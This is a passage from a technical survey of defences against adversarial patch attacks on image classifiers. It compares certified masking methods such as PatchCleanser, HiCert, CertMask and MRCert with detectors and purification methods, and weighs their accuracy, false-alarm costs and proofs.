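Fu and colleagues used a much better generator and newer classifiers, and filling made less difference. DiffPAD masks the patch and fills the hole with the same diffusion model, keeping the surrounding pixels fixed.

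| Classifier and patch attack | No defence | DiffPAD, region masked only | DiffPAD with filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, clean images | 83.9% | not given | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt, Brown and colleagues | 4.7% | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| ConvNeXt, Karmon and colleagues | 3.9% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Swin-V2, clean images | 83.4% | not given | 81.7% |
| Swin-V2, Brown and colleagues | 0.5% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| Swin-V2, Karmon and colleagues | 0.0% | 82.1% | 81.4% |

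Almost all of the recovered accuracy came from finding and masking the patch. Filling the masked region added about two points for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, but slightly lowered accuracy in one of the two tests on Swin-V2, a transformer. Filling makes the picture look better, and it might matter more if the patch hid something important. It also makes DiffPAD slower than Jedi or Segment and Complete, because every image needs two rounds of diffusion.

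A fill can look plausible and still differ from the original content. Fu and colleagues ran DiffPAD twice on a patched face and obtained two different restorations, both of which the recognition network identified correctly. The visible part of the face apparently contained enough information to identify the person. If it had not, the model would still have generated a convincing face, and the user could not have told from the picture that part of it was invented.

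Most of these experiments leave the object visible. Naseer and colleagues placed their smaller patches along the border to avoid covering it. Their largest patch, 95 × 95 pixels, would have hidden too much of the object if placed at random on every image, so they selected 1,000 successful attacks instead. Smoothing gave 90.5% accuracy on these, well above its 71.1% on ordinary clean images. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer has no reason to leave the object visible. If a sticker covers the whole bird in a picture of a bird on a lawn, even a perfect detector leaves the classifier with only the lawn to classify, and a generative model will probably fill the gap with grass.

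### The cost of false alarms

On a clean image, a detector often removes the region that matters most for classification. A saliency map of a clean photograph usually highlights the main object, so Hayes's method tends to black that object out. Hayes found that the method misclassified 12% of clean images, which lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. In the larger test by Naseer and colleagues, on 50,000 images and a different network, accuracy fell by 22.8 percentage points.

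A low false-alarm rate may still be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a patch. In a million images, SentiNet at its measured rates would catch about 98 of the 100 patches and raise about 48,000 false alarms, or nearly 490 for each patch caught. Jujutsu's lower rate would give about 6,700 false alarms, or 69 for each patch caught. No human could usefully check all of SentiNet's alarms, and almost all the images Jujutsu flagged would still be harmless.

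Repairing an image automatically does less harm than rejecting it, because many classifiers still give the right label after losing a harmless region. DiffPAD lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on clean images and raised it by 77.6 points on images with the patch of Brown and colleagues. It would still increase the total number of correct labels only if more than about 2% of all images contained such a patch. For gradient smoothing against a 42 × 42 patch, the threshold is about 7%, assuming the attacker doesn't know about the smoothing. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, DiffPAD would lose about 16,000 correct labels per million images and save about 78. That wouldn't be worthwhile for sorting holiday photographs, but it could be for a car, where one misread stop sign may matter more than thousands of wrong labels for roadside objects.

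## Proved guarantees from masking every possible position

The detectors described so far rely on traits such as strong gradients or high entropy, which an attacker can try to avoid. A defender who knows the patch's maximum size doesn't need such a trait. If the defender masks every possible position in turn, one mask must hide the whole patch, whatever it contains, and the attacker can't influence the classifier's answer for that masked image. This allows the kind of proof that the block search lacked.

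### A mask for every position

*PatchCleanser* blanks out part of the image with square masks. The set of masks has to meet one requirement: for every allowed patch, at least one mask covers it completely. As with the block search, making the masks larger than the patch reduces the number needed. Along one axis, masks of width m that start s pixels apart cover every patch of width up to

p = m − s + 1.

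A patch that starts s − 1 pixels into a mask just fits inside it, and a patch that starts one pixel later starts where the next mask does.

A 32 × 32 patch, which is 2% of a 224 × 224 image, has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. PatchCleanser covers them all with 36 masks, six along each axis. Each mask is 64 pixels wide and hides 8.2% of the image.

### A warning the attacker cannot avoid

The simplest use of the masks is certified detection. The defender classifies the image without a mask and then under each mask, and raises a warning if any masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one.

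Suppose the classifier gives a clean photograph the right label, "dog", under every mask. An attacker adds a patch that changes the unmasked label to "cat". One of the masks covers the patch completely. Under that mask the attacked photograph is identical to the clean one, so the classifier still outputs "dog". The two labels differ, so the defender gets a warning. Even an attacker with full knowledge of the masks and the network cannot design a patch of the allowed size that produces a wrong label without a warning.

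The proof covers only photographs that pass the test when clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this test one-mask agreement in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. With a transformer that labelled 82.5% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, 69.3% of all photographs passed the test for a 32 × 32 patch.

### Recovering the label with a second mask

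When the masked labels disagree, the defender knows that one of them may be right but not which one. A majority vote doesn't help, because most of the masks leave the patch in view. PatchCleanser settles the matter with a second round:

1. It classifies the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority, leaves it in place, and adds every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label stays the same under all of them, it returns that label.
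3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

In this example, an image is a row of nine pixels, each with brightness 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The attacker may overwrite two neighbouring pixels. Four masks cover pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9, so wherever the attack falls, at least one mask hides both overwritten pixels. A toy classifier returns "light" if the visible pixels average more than 5.5, and "dark" otherwise. It labels the clean row "light" under any one or two masks. The table shows the averages and labels for two attacks on pixels 3 and 4.

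| Row after the attack | No mask | Mask 1–3 | Mask 3–5 | Mask 5–7 | Mask 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4.7, dark | 5.0, dark | 6.0, light | 4.0, dark | 4.0, dark |
| 6, 6, 10, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5.8, light | 5.0, dark | 6.0, light | 5.7, light | 5.7, light |

In the first attack, the majority label is wrong. Only mask 3–5 gives a different label. It hides both bad pixels, so adding a second mask never changes its label, and PatchCleanser returns "light". In the second attack, the mask with the minority label is 1–3, which hides the bright pixel but leaves the black one. Its label is "dark", but adding mask 3–5 hides the black pixel too and changes the label to "light". PatchCleanser therefore discards "dark" and returns the majority label, which is correct.

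The general proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. At least one first-round mask covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the first-round labels can't all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label can't pass the second round either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the mask that covers the patch gives a minority label. Everything still visible under that mask is clean, so the label stays the same under every second mask and PatchCleanser returns it.

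With a vision transformer, 62.1% of ImageNet photographs meet the condition for a 32 × 32 patch, and accuracy on clean images is 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. In a test on 1,000 photographs, PatchCleanser's accuracy was 77.2% under a weak attack and 69.9% under a stronger one. The certified accuracy for those photographs was 63.6%, so a better attack might lower the measured accuracy further, but not below that figure.

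Larger patches need larger masks, which hide more of the scene. The certified share falls to 46.1% for a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% for a 112 × 112 one, so it should lie between the two for an 80-pixel patch like the toaster. That is lower than the 59.7% accuracy of Patchwise IHT, but that accuracy applies to a single patch made without knowledge of the defence. Certification also tends to fail when the object is small enough for a mask to hide it. Results vary by class too. Every test photograph of an African hunting dog, a wild species, was certified, but only 4% of those of an Appenzeller, a domestic breed, were.

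The defence takes 672 milliseconds per image on average, about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. Using only four masks reduces this to 79 milliseconds, but each mask is then 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture, and the certified share drops to 44.3%.

### Why a warning is easier to guarantee than a label

To certify detection, the defender checks the clean image under 36 single masks, and certifying the label also requires checking all 630 pairs of different masks. More importantly, the classifier then has to label the image correctly with two holes instead of one, which together can hide 16% of the image.

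For some pictures, a defence can reliably warn of an attack but cannot reliably recover the right label. Suppose a clean picture of a dog and a clean picture of a cat differ only in two pixels, at opposite corners. (Real pictures differ far more, but the same logic applies to larger regions.) Changing one of these pixels in the dog picture to match the cat picture gives the same image as changing the other pixel in the cat picture to match the dog picture. No defence can label this image correctly in both cases, but a detector can reject it. The two-mask condition fails here, as it should, because the two clean pictures are identical once masks hide both corners.

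*PatchCleanser* compares its defence with Minority Reports, an earlier one that only detects attacks. With the same masks, Minority Reports reached a certified rate of 74.3%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, which certifies labels. But the settings of Minority Reports trade certified accuracy against clean accuracy. When both defences had a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60%, so most of the advantage of detection disappeared.

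A warning also leaves the defender without a label. Anyone with a sticker can trigger one on purpose, and that may be all an attacker wants if the system is a car with no human driver to take over. Clean photographs trigger warnings too. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, one-mask agreement failed on 16.0% of the clean photographs that the network labelled correctly and on most of those it labelled wrongly. At those rates, a million clean photographs would trigger about 241,000 warnings, five times as many as SentiNet would raise at its measured rate.

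### HiCert: more certificates and more warnings

Zhou and colleagues designed HiCert to extend certified detection to photographs that fail one-mask agreement. It relies on their observation that when a mask causes a wrong label, the network often assigns that label low confidence. HiCert sets a confidence threshold τ and certifies a clean photograph if every wrong label under a mask has a confidence below τ. At run time, it warns if any masked label differs from the unmasked one, or if the confidence under any mask is below τ.

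The proof again relies on the mask that covers the patch, because the attacker can't change the label or the confidence under that mask. If the clean photograph gets the right label there, a wrong unmasked label differs from it and causes a warning. If the clean photograph gets a wrong label there, the certificate guarantees that the confidence is below τ, which also causes a warning.

The table gives results for 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet, and its last two columns cover only clean photographs. PatchGuard++, an earlier method, takes the opposite approach and ignores a disagreement unless the network is confident about it.

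| Rule | Certified, label correct | Certified and no warning when clean | Correct labels that trigger a warning | Wrong labels without a warning, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% | 6.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% | 3.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 1.1% |
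| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% | 0.2% |

At τ = 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every photograph that the network labels correctly. However, each correctly labelled photograph that HiCert adds gets a different, wrong label under some mask, so HiCert warns about it even when nobody has altered it. The high certification rate is therefore less impressive than it sounds, since a detector that warned about every photograph would certify 100%. If a system needs photographs that are both certified and usable without a warning, one-mask agreement is the best rule in the table, at 69.3% compared with 42.4% for HiCert at τ = 0.8.

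HiCert does make labels given without a warning more reliable. When it raises no warning on a clean photograph, the label is right 97.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement. In one ImageNet test with real attacks, for 94% of photographs, HiCert caught every harmful version that the attack produced, compared with 67.2% for one-mask agreement. HiCert could suit a checkpoint where people inspect every doubtful case, but it could be a poor choice for a system that has to act on most of its inputs.

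### CertMask: one round of masks and a vote

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the label in a single round of masking. It arranges the masks so that each possible patch is covered by k of them, usually with k = 6. If all the masked images get the same label, it returns that label. If the labels differ and one appears exactly k times, it returns that one, on the reasoning that the k masks covering the patch must have produced it. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

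For a 32 × 32 patch on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. The best earlier transformer result they cite is 64.9%, from an improved training method called MSGreedyCutout.

Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch k times and bound the number of masks required. They do not prove that the vote gives the right label, and the nine-pixel row shows that it can be wrong. The four masks there cover every patch exactly once, so k = 1, a setting that Lyu and colleagues also tested. After the second attack, the label "dark" appears exactly once, so the rule returns "dark", although the clean row was light under every mask and pair of masks and the undefended classifier would have given the right label.

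Larger values of k have the same problem. With k = 6, a wrong label that appears exactly six times can win. The vote can also fail if the right label appears seven times and most of the other votes are wrong, because there may then be no label that appears exactly six times, in which case the majority decides. A seventh right vote is quite likely, because a mask that leaves only a sliver of the patch visible will often still disable it.

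Changing the vote would not solve this if the certificate checks the clean image only under single masks. The dog and cat pictures with two different corners can pass that check, and no method can recover both labels. The 75.5% is close to the best rates for certified detection, such as 74.3% for Minority Reports, which suggests that the certificate may check little more than single masks. Until somebody proves that the voting rule works or replaces it, 75.5% should not count as a guaranteed accuracy.

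The saving in computation is also doubtful at this setting. CertMask's work grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, but the masks are only 48 pixels wide and each patch needs six of them, so the formula in *CertMask* gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser usually classifies a clean image under 36 masks and never needs more than 666 different masked images. An appendix to *PatchCleanser* also describes a variant whose work grows in proportion to the number of masks. When two masks give different labels, the variant applies both together and drops the mask whose label doesn't match the result. It certifies the same images as the original but has slightly lower clean accuracy.

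### MRCert: certificates for images that may already be patched

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean photograph with a known label. A defender can use it to estimate accuracy on a test set, but a camera in use delivers images that have no known label and may already contain a patch. For these images, the defender could check whether the network's own label stays the same under every pair of masks. If the clean image would pass this test, a patched version that changes the network's label must fail it, because a mask covering the patch restores the original label.

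*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this with up to four masks. It first checks whether every pair of masks leaves the label unchanged, and returns the label if so. If not, it looks for a single mask under which adding any two more masks doesn't change the label, and returns that label. Two such masks can't give different labels, because the image with both masks applied would need to have both labels. If no single mask passes, it tries pairs of masks in the same way, and if that also fails, it returns the label of the unmasked image.

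The defence issues a certificate when the label stays the same under one more mask than the rule required. That means any three masks in the first case, and any three masks added to the one already in place in the second. The certificate proves that every image differing from the input by one patch would receive the same label. The unpatched original is one of those images, so the returned label is the one the defence would have given the original. That label can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the original.

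If a clean image keeps its correct label under every set of four masks, all its patched versions receive the correct label and a certificate. This holds for 38.7% of ImageNet photographs with a 16 × 16 patch and 15.6% with a 32 × 32 patch. In a test on 500 photographs with real attacks, the defense gave the correct label and a certificate to 35.1% of the images that fooled the undefended network at the smaller patch size and 24.8% at the larger. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, could certify none of these images.

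The extra masks make certificates for clean images harder to obtain, as the table shows for a 32 × 32 patch on ImageNet. The networks and training differ, so small gaps mean little. For the two detection methods, clean accuracy includes correct labels that come with a warning.

| Method | What the certificate covers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | right label | 83.9% | 62.1% |
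| PatchCURE | right label | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | right label | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| MRCert | right label, and a certificate for every patched version | 81.3% | 15.6% |
| CertMask | right label, but the voting rule is unproved | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| One-mask agreement | a warning with every wrong label | 82.5% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | a warning with every wrong label | 82.5% | 82.0% |

### What the same guarantee costs for free pixels

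A defender can also use masks against an attacker who may change any pixels, but a random mask must cover about 96% of the picture to have an even chance of hiding 16 given pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, accept masks this large. Their method keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of n, deletes the others, and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

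If the attacker changes t pixels, a random selection misses all of them with probability

C(n − t, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from n. Let Δ be 1 minus this probability. (It has nothing to do with the Δ of the uncertainty relation.) The attacker can only influence selections that contain a changed pixel, so the share of selections with the right label falls by at most Δ. If this share was above 0.5 + Δ, the right label keeps its majority.

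On MNIST, with k = 45 and t = 8, Δ is 0.38, so the network has to be right on more than 88% of the selections. At t = 12, Δ exceeds 0.5 and even a perfect network would get no certificate. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against any 8 changed pixels, with about 97% accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 pixels. These certificates hold only with high probability, because the method estimates the shares from a sample of selections. They are still much stronger than the recovery theorem, which on MNIST allows at most one bad pixel and seven coefficients. Levine and Feizi only have to protect the label, not restore the image.

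For patches, Levine and Feizi replaced the random pixels with a vertical strip or a square block, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). There are only as many strips as the image has columns, so the method can try them all, and the certificate becomes certain. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), a paper on a later defence, gives the share of strips of width s that touch a patch of width m in an image of width w:

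(m + s − 1) / w.

A 32-pixel patch overlaps 56 of the 224 possible strips that are 25 pixels wide, so it can change at most a quarter of the votes. Each strip contains 5,600 pixels. If the method instead kept 5,600 pixels at random, the chance of missing all 1,024 pixels of the patch would be about one in 10⁵³. A strip misses the patch far more often only because both are contiguous.

| Method | Attacker may change | Pixels | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
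|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized ablation | any pixels | 16 | about half |
| Derandomized smoothing | one 32 × 32 patch | 1,024 | 14.0% |
| ViP, a later smoothing method | one 32 × 32 patch | 1,024 | 41.4% |
| PatchCleanser | one 32 × 32 patch | 1,024 | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser | one 64 × 64 patch | 4,096 | 46.1% |

PatchCleanser certifies 59.0% of photographs against patches of about 1,500 pixels and 46.1% against patches of 4,096, so its rate falls to half somewhere between those sizes. That is roughly 100 to 250 times the number of pixels at which randomized ablation certifies half. Part of the difference comes from newer networks and better methods. The original smoothing method classified only 44.4% of clean photographs correctly, because a narrow strip often doesn't show enough of the object. ViP raised this to 70.8% with a transformer, still well below the accuracy of masking methods,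 which leave most of the picture visible.

Free-pixel certificates have improved too. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) lists a later probabilistic method by Jia and colleagues and a deterministic one by Hammoudeh and Lowd. Its own method, Box-NN, gives better certificates than randomized ablation at most pixel budgets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. But better proofs alone are unlikely to extend certificates to anywhere near a thousand free pixels. No proof can certify a label that an attack can change, and in tests by Croce and colleagues, 50 free pixels were enough to fool ordinary networks on more than 94% of photographs.

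### Does a good detector imply a good classifier?

Tramèr (2021) argues in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for many attacks, detection is hardly an easier research problem than recovery, despite the gap between the two. Suppose a detector labels a clean image x correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of it. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that is robust to attacks within ε/2.

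Given an attacked image, the classifier first runs the detector and returns its label if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise it searches the images within ε/2 of the attacked one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. The search must succeed, because the original image x is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it must be right. The same idea appears in coding theory, where a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

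The search would take far too long in practice. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers robust, so a detector that implies such a classifier is suspect. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One claimed 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Most of the evaluations had used attacks that ignored the detector. Proved results fit the theory much better. One certified classifier reached 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change every pixel by 4/255 of the brightness range, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

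The argument applies directly to free pixels, because the number of pixels that differ between two images is a proper distance. If a detector withstands any 100 changed pixels, then there is a slow classifier that withstands any 50.

This does not hold for patches because, as Tramèr explains, patch size does not obey the triangle inequality. If one image differs from a second by a 32-pixel square in the top left corner, and the second differs from a third by a 32-pixel square in the bottom right, the smallest square containing all the differences between the first and the third is 224 pixels wide, more than the 64 the triangle inequality would allow.

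The proof can't be repaired, because a perfect detector for nearly the largest possible patch doesn't imply that a robust classifier exists for even the smallest one. The dog and cat pictures that differ in two opposite corners show this. A detector that accepts only these two pictures is never wrong against a square patch up to 223 pixels wide, because no such patch can reach both corners and turn one picture into the other. Yet no classifier for these pictures can withstand a change to a single corner pixel.

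A version of Tramèr's theorem still holds if we count patches instead of measuring their size. Suppose a detector withstands two patches of a given size. Given an image with one patch, the classifier searches all images that differ from it by one more patch. These include the clean image, and all of them differ from it by at most two patches, so any label the detector accepts is right. Conversely, a classifier that withstands one patch yields a slow detector that withstands two.

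PatchCleanser and MRCert follow the same pattern with a practical amount of computation, because they mask a region instead of searching through every possible content for it. One mask is enough to guarantee a warning against one patch, and two masks guarantee the correct label. Certifying an image that is already patched takes four masks, because a second patch could be anywhere. Tramèr's plausibility test should therefore compare a claim to detect two patches with the best known classification accuracy against one patch, since a claim to detect one patch, however good, implies nothing comparable about classifiers.

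## When the corruption is split or its size is unknown

Guarantees for patches assume one region of known maximum size. An attacker who uses two stickers, or one larger than the defender expected, breaks that assumption. In a 224 × 224 image, one 80 × 80 square has 21,025 possible positions, while two squares have about 2 × 10⁸ joint placements and three have about 1.5 × 10¹².

The attacker can also split a single 80 × 80 square into smaller pieces without changing any more pixels. The table shows how many ways the pieces can be placed, including overlapping placements.

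| Number of squares | Side of each | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2 × 10⁴ |
| 4 | 40 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 16 | 20 | 5 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 64 | 10 | 3 × 10²⁰⁹ |
| 6,400 | 1 | 10⁸³¹⁵ |

By the formula t + log D, 64 small squares need only slightly more measurements than one large square (6,882 compared with 6,410), while scattered pixels need 25,547. But searching for several patches is slow. Testing every pair of 80-pixel blocks, as Patchwise IHT tests single blocks, would take about 10,500 times as long, or hours instead of seconds. A defender could instead remove one block at a time, but this wouldn't guarantee removing the patches rather than ordinary parts of the image, such as bushes.

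### When no mask covers all the damage

In the nine-pixel row, the classifier returns "light" if the visible pixels average more than 5.5. PatchCleanser withstood the attack on pixels 3 and 4 because one mask covered both. The table shows the averages for two attacks that no single mask can cover.

| Row after the attack | No mask | Mask 1–3 | Mask 3–5 | Mask 5–7 | Mask 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
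| 6, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6, 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 0, 6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

All the labels agree on "dark", so PatchCleanser returns "dark" in the first round, and a detector using the same masks gives no warning. The second attack changes two pixels, the same number as the attack that failed, and the only difference is that they are far apart.

*PatchCleanser* acknowledges that underestimating the patch's size or shape undermines the defence. Spread-out patches can defeat real defences built for one region, which may even certify the wrong label. The proof behind the certificate still holds because it never covered such attacks.

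Whether a square mask can cover the damage depends on the smallest square that contains it, not on the number of changed pixels. A defence against 32 × 32 patches also covers a star, a ring or a dozen separate dots if they fit inside one 32 × 32 square. It does not cover a one-pixel-wide scratch from corner to corner of the image, although the scratch changes only 224 pixels and the square contains 1,024.

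### What it costs to allow for more

Overestimating the size does fairly little harm. Preparing for a 64 × 64 patch when the real one is 32 × 32 lowers the certified share from 62.1% to 46.1% but hardly changes clean accuracy. Even when the defender prepares for 112 × 112 patches, clean accuracy stays above 80%.

Allowing for unknown shapes causes a larger drop in the share of images that can be certified. *PatchCleanser* considers every rectangle that covers up to 1% of the image, from long thin strips to a 22 × 22 square. Six mask shapes cover them all. For instance, a rectangle between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide, so a 12 × 83 mask covers it. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, *PatchCleanser* certified 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be a square covering 1% of the image.

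For several patches, the defender applies several masks at once. K patches require every combination of K masks, and the certificate requires the right label under every combination of 2K. With 36 masks, the numbers grow quickly:

| Patches | Combinations in the first round | Combinations to check for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 630 |
| 2 | 630 | 58,905 |
| 3 | 7,140 | 1,947,792 |

At about 17 milliseconds per classification, certifying one photograph would take 11 seconds for one patch, 17 minutes for two and nine hours for three. With more patches, the masks also hide more of the scene. *PatchCleanser* certified 63.2% of photographs against one patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each, even though the attacker changes the same number of pixels in both cases.

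Guaranteeing a warning is again easier than guaranteeing the correct label. For two patches, the classifier only has to give the right label under every pair of masks, since one pair hides both patches. PatchCleanser already requires this to certify a photograph against one patch, so every photograph it certifies also has a guaranteed warning against two patches of the same size. According to *SpaNN*, ViP, the smoothing method for transformers, also handles two patches, using windows that are guaranteed to hide any two patches of known size.

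Some defences try to avoid fixing the size in advance. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) first estimates the patch's size and then passes the estimate to an existing certified defence. The certificate is only as reliable as the estimate, and an estimate that is too small causes the same failure as in the nine-pixel row. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) trains a network for patches of varying size, proportions and position. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 patches, with 86% clean accuracy. Chiang and colleagues found that certified robustness carried over surprisingly well between patch shapes.

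A defense that assumes nothing about patch size can also fail against large patches. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested one such defense, FNC, on a program that finds people in photographs. At the usual patch size, average precision stayed above 53 against every patch. As the patches grew, it stayed above 60 against patches made without knowledge of FNC but dropped quickly against patches made with knowledge of FNC.

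### A detector that works for one, two or four patches

*SpaNN* describes a detector whose running time does not depend on the number of patches. The detector uses the activations of a network's first layer, which form a coarse map of the image. For each of 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the highest activation, it marks every point above the threshold, groups neighbouring marked points into clusters, and records how many clusters there are and how tightly packed they are. A small network then predicts from these 20 sets of measurements whether the image contains a patch.

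Using many thresholds avoids picking a single one that an attacker could stay just below. The small network learned only from images with one patch, but it worked equally well on images with more patches. The table gives detection accuracy on ImageNet for clean images and successful attacks combined. Each patch is 32 × 32, so four patches also cover four times the area of one.

| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
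|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |

Themis looks for one dense area of activity and checks whether covering it changes the label. With two patches, the uncovered one can keep the label wrong, which probably explains the drop. SpaNN does not need this check and also detects patches that fail to fool the classifier. Its adaptive test covered only single patches on a person detector, so it was narrower than these results. In that test, patches optimised to evade SpaNN lost their effect faster than SpaNN lost accuracy.

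### SuperPure

SpaNN only gives a warning. Khalili, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SuperPure*, try to restore the label, whatever the number of patches. They use super-resolution, in which a network trained on ordinary photographs enlarges a small picture and invents plausible detail. The method has four steps:

1. Shrink the image by a factor of four in each direction, averaging each 4 × 4 block into one pixel.
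2. Enlarge the result to the original size with the super-resolution network.
3. Compare the two versions pixel by pixel and black out every pixel whose colour has moved by more than 0.7, where each channel runs from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until fewer than four new pixels are blacked out.

Averaging destroys a patch's fine pattern, and the network replaces it with something more natural. In one example, the mean squared error was 0.61 inside the patch and 0.08 elsewhere. The printed algorithm applies the mask backwards, so it would keep the suspicious pixels and delete the rest. The full version, SuperPure+, adds a final step that enlarges the whole image to twice its size and shrinks it back, without blacking anything out.

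Khalili and colleagues tested the method against an existing attack that spreads faint changes over many small regions, with a budget of 12% of the image.

| Defence | Clean images | Distributed patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser | 69% | 0% |
| PAD | 48% | 39% |
| SuperPure, masking only | 71% | 0% |
| SuperPure+ | 80% | 59% |

The abstract gives the last figure as 58%. All of that gain comes from the final step. The threshold of 0.7 means a change of about 103 grey levels in every channel, so the masking step misses faint changes completely. SuperPure+ thus uses one mechanism for strong patches and another for weak, dispersed ones. PatchCleanser's zero is expected from its proof, since no single mask covers damage spread across the picture.

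The attack does not appear to have been adapted to SuperPure+. It was built to survive masking, and Khalili and colleagues describe no attempt to make it survive the final enlargement. They did test single patches optimised through the whole defence. ResNet-152 kept 60.4% accuracy against patches of 48 × 48 pixels and 51.5% at 64 × 64, compared with 74.2% and 70.6% when the attacker did not know about the defence. Accuracy also stayed high when an attacker with full knowledge of the method placed several 32 × 32 patches on an image, but those patches could change each pixel by only 8/255 of the brightness range. An informed attacker with several patches of unlimited strength remains untested, so 59% is better read as a result against one attack than as the method's robustness.

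Two of the comparisons also look too favourable. The final step raised clean accuracy by 8 to 10 points, but the undefended networks started unusually low. EfficientNet-B0, for example, scored 60.8%, where about 77% is normal, so the step may partly be compensating for how the test images were prepared. Khalili and colleagues measured 36.6 seconds per image for PatchCleanser with 49 masks, whereas *PatchCleanser* reports an average of 0.67 seconds with 36 masks. SuperPure+ took 0.58 seconds, so its advertised 98% time saving may largely disappear on another setup.

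### Can scattered changes go unnoticed?

As the pieces shrink to single pixels, there is no region left to find. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, worked out when detection becomes impossible for purely random data. The data are n independent numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The attacker looks at them and then adds a, subtracts a or does nothing to each one. The result depends on

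G(a) = (4/π) Σ (−1)ᵏ/(2k + 1) · exp(−(2k + 1)²π²/2a²),

summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the attacker has to leave a smaller share than G(a) unchanged, a detector can catch the attack almost every time once n is large. If the attacker may leave slightly more than G(a) unchanged, there is an attack that no detector can distinguish from clean data.

| Size of each change, in standard deviations | Largest share that can change undetectably |
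|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.5% |

The last row shows how the attacker hides the changes. About 0.27% of the numbers lie more than 3 from zero. If the attacker moves one of them from 3.5 to −2.5, another has to move from about −2.5 to 3.5 so that the data as a whole still look normal. Every number moved inward needs a replacement like this, so at most about 0.54% of the numbers can change.

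To do this, the attacker must see the data first. Changes chosen blindly would increase the spread of the data, so a detector could notice much smaller changes. When all 50,176 numbers are changed, blind changes become noticeable at roughly 0.07 standard deviations (ignoring constants), while well-chosen ones can stay hidden at nearly ten times that size.

In this model, contiguous corruption is much easier to find than scattered corruption. Suppose the attacker changes 5,027 of 50,176 numbers by 2 standard deviations each. If the changed numbers are scattered, no test can find them, because they make up 10% of the data, far below the limit of 63%. If they fill a solid disc, the share left unchanged inside the disc is zero, below G(2) = 37%, and a defender who applies Smirnov's test to each of the 21,025 possible discs will almost certainly find the right one.

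Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually resemble each other, unlike random numbers. A single white pixel in a blue sky therefore stands out, even though white is common elsewhere in the picture. For this reason the thresholds are not limits for images, but they suggest that scattered changes are easiest to hide in grainy or finely textured areas.

### Detecting sparse attacks in batches

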